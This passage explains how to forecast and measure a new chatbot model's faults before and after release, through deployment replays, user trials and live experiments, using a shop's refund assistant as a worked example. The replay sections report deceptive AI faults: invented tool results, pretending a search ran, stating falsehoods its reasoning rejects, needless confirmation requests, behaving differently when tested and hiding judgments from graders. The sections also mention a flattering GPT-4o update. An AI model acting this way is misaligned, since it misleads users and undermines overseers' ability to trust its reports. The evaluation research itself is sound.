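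Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 times across the forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
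| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

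A forecast is useful only if it beats an easy guess, and the easiest is that every rate will stay the same. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p by how surprising it made the real outcome of K faults in N replies:

score = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p))/N

Lower scores are better, and like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. The simulation beat the no-change guess on 11 of 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. That average depends heavily on the most common faults. The simulation would have had the better average if we left out cases where the model stated as fact something its own reasoning treated as untrue. Leaving out misstated tool results instead would have more than doubled the gap by which it lost.

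The simulation came closer than the no-change guess on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine whose rates changed less. That is encouraging because large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody can know before the release which faults will change, so the shop should compare each forecast for B with A's real rate and read the replies behind any large difference before acting on it.

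Williams and colleagues also corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, which made the comparison with those forecasts less clear. The simulation still predicted rates better on six of nine faults, but the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

The search for new faults has succeeded only once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and although the automated audit was run only afterwards, it would have found the fault before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of fault. A fault with a rate of 0.003% would be expected to occur about 20 times in that many conversations, so the audit would almost certainly have found it if it catches anything that occurs at least ten times. That assumption is hard to check, since nobody has a list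 of the faults an audit missed.

### Separating the causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real system or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The requests in this replay are of the same kind as the real ones, so any gap between its failure rate and the real rate must come from the replay environment or from chance. Any gap between GPT-5.4's failure rates when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own reflects the change in conversations.

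The two errors multiply:

real rate/forecast = (real rate/replay on B's conversations) × (replay on B's conversations/replay on A's conversations)

Suppose the shop forecasts wrong promises in 0.5% of B's replies, a replay on B's own conversations gives 0.6%, and the real rate is 0.9%. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8, which is the product of 1.5 from the environment (0.9/0.6) and 1.2 from the conversations (0.6/0.5). One factor can also be above 1 and the other below 1, so that they partly cancel and make a poor replay look accurate.

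In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their replay software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be more accurate.

The shop can run part of this check before B goes live by replaying A on A's own conversations. If A wrongly promises money in 0.5% of real replies but only 0.2% of replayed ones, the replay is missing something, perhaps the order searches that sometimes fail. The shop should fix that before relying on any forecast for B.

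The estimate should probably also use the most recent conversations. In the ChatGPT data, the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system's instructions during those weeks may explain some of that variation, but they are another reason to prefer recent data.

### Whether the model notices the replay

Replaying real conversations also removes many of the clues that let a model recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In the traditional tests, it often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called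 `solution.py`.

The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that it was being evaluated. These mentions appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. All the rates under replay were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. These conditions favoured replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own style.

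Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with real situations in which agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that infers the wrong purpose could therefore fail a test even if it would behave correctly in real use.

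### Simulating the tools

An agent's replies depend on what its tools return, and the data those tools read has usually changed since the original conversation. If the shop replays a refund request from March against today's database, the order will already show a refund, and B will rightly refuse to refund it again.

Williams and colleagues tackled this problem with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A second language model played the part of the tools and made up what each would have returned. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave it four kinds of help:

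- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's fault rates in the replay were also similar to its real ones, which is better evidence because two runs can look equally real and still lead to different behaviour.

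OpenAI has continued to use the method, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The shop would benefit most from a copy of the order database as it was when each customer wrote.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish the text. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better on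 a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That average is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. A few rates close to zero can inflate a raw ratio like this, but a weak result makes sense because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

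Public data also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.973). Petri is meant to test for serious dangers such as deception, so the agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal those dangers too, or that everyday faults largely determine Petri's overall scores. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open, and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

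A new shop with no conversations of its own could start with public ones, but these would contain few questions about its returns policy. An established shop has better data in its own records.

### What a replay can miss

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits that try to provoke failures. Replays can't replace those methods, partly because some disasters are too rare to turn up in them. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If none of the shop's 20,000 replays reveals another customer's address, the rule of three still allows for up to 12 such replies a month.

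Replaying old conversations also can't test new features. If the shop starts accepting photos on the day it switches to B, its old conversations won't contain any photos to replay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access. Customers may also change what they ask once they find out what B can do, and a replay can't show this. Nor can it show users' complaints, which *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses to find unexpected faults after release.

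Privacy rules narrow the sample further. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used for improving models. It also left out business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining users. The shop has to check that it may send old conversations to B's supplier, even if it replaces the real names and addresses with made-up ones.

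The graders are the last weak point. Several of OpenAI's definitions depend on the model's written reasoning. One, for example, covers stating something that the reasoning treats as untrue. If a future model leaves that judgment out of its written reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model is no more honest. The check after release won't reveal the problem, because it uses the same graders. If they miss half the faults both times, the forecast can match the measured outcome perfectly while both are half the true rate. The shop should define faults by what the reply and the order record show, and have staff check a sample of the graders' verdicts.

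### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

A test can sometimes give warning of a failure before it happens. The same message can produce a safe reply on one run and a harmful one on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful reply the message's elicitation probability. Even tiny probabilities add up over many messages. If each of the shop's 80,000 monthly messages had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing someone's address, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be 55%.

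Usually a few messages are much riskier than the rest, so the method forecasts how risky the worst ones will be in a larger set. It gives each message a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. For many kinds of distribution, the theory of extreme values predicts that the highest scores will follow a straight line:

ln(share of messages with a higher score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

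Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. The riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1%, or 10⁻². On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of messages shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here from 3 to 2, then to 1.33 and 0.89. The shop should therefore expect the worst of 10,000 messages to cause a leak about 5% of the time (10⁻¹·³³), and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time (10⁻⁰·⁸⁹).

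The researchers tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

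Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers generated 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that future messages come from the same population as the test messages, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve, and one unusual message among them can shift the forecast a lot. For the shop, the main obstacle may be the cost of generating enough replies. It would need about 10,000 replies to a single message with an elicitation probability of 0.1% to see ten failures.

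*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure such probabilities with fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results to match the original. This requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from a supplier is unlikely to have.

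## Controlled studies with recruited users

A replay can't show what customers do with B's replies. Customers may leave out an important detail, misread the answer or ignore it. To measure this, researchers recruit people, give them tasks to do with the system, and record what they achieve. The system's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it.

### When good models don't help their users

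The clearest example is an Oxford trial of medical advice from chatbots, described in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 1,298 people in Britain read scenarios written by doctors and had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance. Some participants used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly web searches.

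The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* gives the results:

| | Found a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where or how often they occurred, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the same bleeding on the brain, GPT-4o told the one who reported a "terrible" headache to rest in a dark room and the one who reported the "worst headache ever" to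 go to hospital.

The participants weren't ill, and they might have described real symptoms of their own more carefully. The models tested are also old. OpenAI said in 2026 that its current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That should help when users leave things out, but it would take another trial to show whether users make better decisions.

### Designing the study

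The first choice is what to compare the system with:

| Comparison group | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| People with no AI | The effect of having AI at all |
| People using their usual resources, such as web search | What the system adds to what they already have |
| People using the current model | The effect of switching to the candidate |

The shop needs the third comparison. It should assign people to A or B at random, because people who would choose the newer model may be better with computers. Comparing different people also takes large samples. If 66% of participants get the right outcome with A, the shop needs about 930 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 72% with B.

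Each task should have a known right outcome. For example, the shop could tell a participant that she bought headphones three weeks ago, has opened them and wants her money back, and its refund policy would determine the right outcome. The instructions should show her an order page instead of a summary, which she might paste into the chat. A bonus for reaching the right outcome gives her some reason to care, though less than a customer who has lost $80 would have.

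Excluding participants who drop out can reverse a result. Suppose researchers assign 200 people to each of two models, A and B. With A, 180 finish and 126 of them succeed. With B, 140 finish and 105 succeed. Among those who finished, B looks better, at 75% to 70%. But among everyone assigned, 63% succeeded with A and only 52.5% with B. The researchers should count everyone they assigned, since a real user who gives up hasn't solved the problem either. They should also write down this rule and their main outcome before the study starts.

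### Four weeks with a chatbot

Some effects take longer than one session to appear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

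On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused them.

The comparison between voice and text is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. At the same daily usage, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, but the effects were small, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.11 on scales running from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. After Holm's correction for 16 tests (four outcomes, each with four comparisons against the default versions), the effects of voice on dependence are still significant, but the engaging voice's effect on loneliness (p = 0.02 before correction) is not.

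The condition "at the same daily usage" matters because people talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed to the text version for 4.4. Adjusting for usage removes any effect of the extra time, but a company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the total effect.

People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but people who became lonelier during the month for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more often. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign how much time people spend with the chatbot. A newer model that talks to users differently could also produce different results.

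### Programmers who didn't want to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers, run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The programmers worked on large projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Randomising tasks instead of people let the researchers compare each programmer's work with and without AI, so they needed far fewer programmers.

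Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The raw difference in time was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the programmers' forecasts helped to correct for this.

The choice of outcome mattered as much as the random assignment. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that measured productivity in lines of code would have found a large gain. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring the time to finish them.

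The result applies to experienced programmers working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

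METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

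Withheld tasks can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 35%, but if the programmer submits only the first half, the experiment will find 10%.

Other evidence from 2026 points to larger gains but is weaker. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May typically said that AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how wrong such impressions had been. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. He assumed that a line of code is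 worth as much as before, which the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. The shop should have less trouble, because few people would refuse to spend 20 minutes with A instead of B.

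### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Comparing an AI system with people doesn't show how well people do when they use it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients in steps. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of experts. It chooses questions about the patient's history, then chooses which tests to order, and revises its ideas as results arrive.

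According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex simulated cases. With textbooks and online references, physicians did so in 36% of cases, compared with 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

An earlier version of the study compared the system only with physicians who had no references. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this denied the physicians resources they would normally use, and that 21 physicians were too few for broad conclusions. The new results partly address the first objection, because the system kept a large lead when physicians could look things up. But the physicians still worked without colleagues or specialist teams.

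The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose simulated cases more accurately than individual physicians. It doesn't show whether physicians would make better decisions with the system's help, or whether patients would recover more often. No real patients answered the system's questions, either. The Oxford trial shows how much accuracy can fall when a system has to get its information from people, although a system that asks for missing details may lose less.

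Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would test whether the system can get the facts from real patients. To find out whether it improves care, researchers would also have to randomly choose which physicians or patients use it.

### Planting errors to measure reliance

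To measure appropriate reliance (accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice), the shop can plant errors in some replies and watch what people do.

Suppose it recruits 400 people and assigns half to each model. Everyone handles six requests with the returns policy open in another window, as a careful customer might. In two of the six, chosen at random, the assistant's search tool returns an altered policy, for example with a deadline of 60 days instead of 30. The model then gives the wrong answer in its own style. After each reply, the participant has to act: send the item back, keep it or ask for a member of staff. Here are some invented results:

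| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on correct replies | 720 of 800 (90%) | 744 of 800 (93%) |
| Acted on wrong replies | 280 of 400 (70%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

B's users are more likely to act on its mistakes. Each person saw two wrong replies, so the results come in pairs. If the correlation within pairs is 0.3, the standard error of the ten-point difference is about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is 3 to 17 points.

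The shop also has to consider how often each model is wrong. If A gives wrong advice in 10% of real conversations and B in 8%, then A misleads 7% of customers (0.10 × 0.70) and B misleads 6.4% (0.08 × 0.80). B still does less harm, but its advantage is smaller than the difference in error rates.

These figures depend on how the shop plants the errors. If a third of the replies are wrong, people may become suspicious and check more than customers would. If only one in ten is wrong, the shop would need more than three times as many participants to see the same number of wrong replies. An altered policy also produces confident mistakes, whereas a model's natural mistakes may be more hedged. Replaying real mistakes would be more realistic, but A's mistakes may be easier to spot than B's. A few participants should do the tasks with the policy alone, to show how many would have chosen the wrong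 action anyway.

When a study plants errors in a model's replies, researchers should tell participants beforehand that some replies may be inaccurate, though not necessarily which ones. Afterwards, they should point out each planted error, give the correct information and let participants withdraw their data. This debrief is essential in a medical study, because a participant might otherwise remember the false advice when she is ill.

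### Whether the results arrive too late

The main objection to such trials is that they are slow. OpenAI had retired the version of ChatGPT used in the Oxford trial by the month after the results came out. METR's first estimate was probably out of date within a year.

However, researchers can reuse the scenarios, answer key and analysis plan to run the same trial on the next model with new participants. The Oxford team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries. Some findings, such as which symptoms people forget to mention, may also outlast the model.

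The shop could run a one-week study for each serious candidate and include the current model every time. Otherwise, it could mistake a difference between groups of participants for a difference between models. A short study can't detect effects like those the MIT and OpenAI trial looked for over four weeks, but a customer returning headphones doesn't usually need the model for that long.

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the customer. Such simulated users can produce thousands of conversations overnight, but they may act better informed and more patient than people. According to the publisher's summary of the Oxford trial (Nature Asia, 2026), existing benchmarks and simulated interactions failed to predict the problems that arose with real users.

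The shop should therefore check simulated users against a study it has already run with people. It can give them the same tasks and see whether they succeed about as often, leave out the same details and favour the same model. Suppose real participants forget to give the purchase date in 30% of conversations, but simulated users do so in only 5%. The simulation will then undervalue a model that asks for the date. Instructing the simulated users to leave out the date more often may fix this, but the shop should check the adjusted version against a different human study from the one used to adjust it. Even then, if a simulated customer accepts a planted error, that is weak evidence that a person would believe it, so the shop should keep testing reliance with people even after it moves other tests to simulated users.

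## Live randomised experiments, and whether offline scores predict them

Recruited participants know they are in a study and are only pretending to return headphones. A live experiment measures how B affects the shop's real customers, but it takes weeks and exposes them to a candidate that may be worse. Companies therefore want to know how well offline scores predict the results of live experiments.

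### Setting up the experiment

The shop should randomly assign each customer, not each conversation, to A or B. Otherwise a customer who asks about a parcel on Monday and again on Thursday might get different answers from A and B. If the assistant keeps notes on earlier conversations, B might also use notes that A wrote.

Experiments usually assign customers to models with a hash function, which turns each account number into a number that looks random but never changes, so a customer always gets the same model. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a design-tool test that sorted users into 1,000 buckets this way. Each version went to 1% of users for four days and then to 10%, which limits the damage if a version is broken.

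It can also make sense to randomise by staff member or by conversation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial at Alibaba that randomly assigned 5,940 customer-service staff to work with or without a tool that suggests replies. Their 2.56 million chats are therefore grouped by staff member and aren't independent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, randomised by conversation when they tested versions of OpenHands, a coding agent. This allowed one person to compare two versions, though most users contributed only one session.

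The shop also needs a primary metric that it can observe in real use. In its support-agent example, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) counts a problem as solved if the customer neither goes to a member of staff nor makes contact again within seven days. The shop can use the same measure, but it would also count a problem as solved when a customer gives up and doesn't write again. Staff should therefore also score a random sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which model was used. Their scores provide live figures for the guardrails on wrong promises of money and wrongful refusals.

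*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes Microsoft's effort to replace the three models that suggest code as programmers type with one. The team chose target metrics before each experiment and used guardrails such as how many suggestions people accepted and how much of the accepted code they kept. Its first combined model, which replaced two of the three, cut the wait for a suggestion by 6.8%, with no statistically significant loss on any guardrail. The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove there was no loss, so it also checks the confidence intervals and delays release if they include losses it considers too large. Fixing the largest acceptable loss in advance, as in the shop's plan, leaves less to argue about afterwards.

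An experiment should change one thing at a time. When the Copilot team kept the model the same and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. A later comparison changed both the model and the editor's settings, so it can't show how much the model contributed. Dismissals fell by 10.1% in that comparison, but the result was not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

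The shop should fix the duration in advance and run the experiment for whole weeks, because people who write on Saturday may have different problems from those who write on Monday. Most of the Copilot experiments ran for at least seven days, and some for 14. The shop could run its own for two weeks, then wait another week to see whether the last customers write again.

Before looking at any outcome, the shop should check that the groups have the planned sizes. Suppose it planned to split 8,000 customers evenly but recorded 4,180 with A and 3,820 with B. For an even split of N people, the standard deviation of a group's size is √N/2, here about 45. B's group is 180 customers too small, or four standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. Perhaps B is slow to start and the software doesn't record customers who leave before its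 first reply. Those customers are probably among the least satisfied, so leaving them out would make B look better than it is. The shop should find the fault and run the experiment again.

Small imbalances in group size are normal. Alibaba's groups had 2,895 and 3,045 people. If Alibaba planned an even split, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Experimenters usually flag a problem only when that probability is much lower, such as 0.1%.

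Novelty can also distort a result, because people may use a new assistant more out of curiosity, or less because they liked the old one. An analyst can check for this by comparing the effect on the same users in their first and second weeks. If B raises use by 4% in the first week and 1% in the second, the average of 2.5% is a poor forecast for next month. The shop's customers write too rarely to notice a change of model, but people who use a product every day probably will.

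### How many users the experiment needs

In a live experiment, A and B serve different people, so the shop can't pair results item by item. For 80% power, the number of users in each group is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Suppose the company behind a popular chatbot wants to detect a rise in the share of users who give a thumbs-down, from 2.0% to 2.1%:

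7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.021 × 0.979) / 0.001² ≈ 315,000 users per group

Even this small rise means 100,000 more people with a complaint in a product with 100 million users. If the shop's 20,000 monthly conversations come from 16,000 customers, the shop would need more than three years to detect the same change.

The shop is looking for a larger effect. If A solves 82% of customers' problems by the live measure, detecting a rise to 85% takes about 2,400 customers per group. An even split provides that many in nine days. If the shop gave B to only 10% of customers, a two-week experiment would have about a 60% chance of detecting the rise. Large companies can experiment on 1% of their users, but a small shop may have to expose half its customers to get an answer. It can still start by giving B to 5% of customers for a few days to catch obvious faults.

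The guardrail on wrong promises of money is harder to check. If both models have a true rate of 2%, ruling out a rise of half a percentage point takes about 12,300 customers per group, or more than six weeks of traffic, and someone would have to check every conversation. The shop will get better evidence about these promises from its offline test with extra refund requests.

### Stopping at the first significant result

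A manager who can see the results every day will be tempted to stop the experiment as soon as B is significantly better. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the manager checks once a day for 14 days with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%, more than four times the intended risk. As with the 12 metrics, every check adds to the risk, though by less than an unrelated test would, because each day's total includes the earlier days' data.

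Sequential methods allow early checks without raising the overall risk. In a group sequential design, the shop decides in advance when it will check and uses a stricter limit each time. Here are the p-values needed to stop at each of five equally spaced checks, with an overall false-alarm risk of 5%:

| Share of the data collected | Pocock's method | O'Brien and Fleming's method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
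| 40% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but it needs about 23% more users than an ordinary test if the experiment runs to the end. O'Brien and Fleming's method needs only about 3% more because it leaves most of the permitted risk of a false positive for the last check.

"Always-valid" methods let the shop check as often as it likes. They are based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that A and B are equal. If the claim is true, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long she plays. The test calculates from the data how much money she would have, and reports a difference if the amount reaches $20. These methods give wider intervals. In one common version, the interval extends at least three standard errors on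 each side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

Even with a valid method, the shop should be quicker to stop for harm than for success. A result from the first three days covers only part of the week and may reflect novelty. It also tends to exaggerate the effect, as significant results from small samples do.

### Using data from before the experiment

Much of the variation in a live experiment comes from differences between people that existed before it began. A programmer who accepted 200 of a coding assistant's suggestions last month will probably accept many this month with either model. The analyst can remove the predictable part:

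adjusted result = Y − θ(X − average X)

Here Y is a user's result during the experiment, X is the same user's result before it, and θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Suppose users with B accept an average of 43 suggestions and users with A accept 41. If B's group already averaged one more than A's in the month before the experiment, and θ is 0.6, the adjustment subtracts 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 suggestions from the gap of 2, leaving 1.4.

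If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the chatbot company would need about 236,000 users per group instead of 315,000. X must be measured before the experiment, or the adjustment might remove some of the model's effect. The method would help the shop little, since most of its customers have no recent conversations to compare with.

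Chen and colleagues instead used predicted ratings as extra data. People rated only about 5% of OpenHands interactions, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from signs such as the user's tone and whether the agent's code was sent to the project. They combined the real and predicted ratings with PPI++, the method that adjusts human labels with a judge's scores. This made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower. Narrowing them that much would normally take 2.7 times as many ratings.

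That gain seems too large. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which should narrow an interval by about 4% (1 − √(1 − 0.29²)). Perhaps the model made predictions for sessions it was trained on, which would make it look more accurate than it is and make the intervals too narrow. Anyone copying the method can avoid this by making predictions only for sessions left out of training.

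### What clicks, ratings and return visits leave out

Most users don't give ratings. In the Alibaba trial, customers gave about 0.39 million ratings for 2.56 million chats, or roughly 15%. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. For example, OpenHands users who gave ratings sent more messages than those who didn't.

A change in who gives ratings can look like a change in quality. Suppose 15% of the shop's customers are unhappy, and 10% of the unhappy ones leave a rating but only 2% of the happy ones do. Then 47% of ratings are bad. If B ends each conversation by cheerfully asking for feedback, and this doubles the share of happy customers who rate to 4%, only 31% of ratings will be bad, although just as many customers are unhappy. The shop can avoid this particular error by dividing bad ratings by all customers assigned to each model, which gives 1.5% in both cases.

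Ratings also measure what people like, which may not be good for them. A customer who is told she will get a refund may give a thumbs-up before she learns that the policy doesn't allow it. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when a GPT-4o update that flattered users did well in a live experiment.

A company can also raise satisfaction with its assistant by giving it easier work. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe support agents at the bank Nubank, which measures satisfaction with its AI and its staff separately. They warn that transferring frustrated customers to staff improves the AI's rating but gives staff more work. The shop should report satisfaction among everyone assigned to B, including those who ended up with staff, alongside the share of problems solved without staff.

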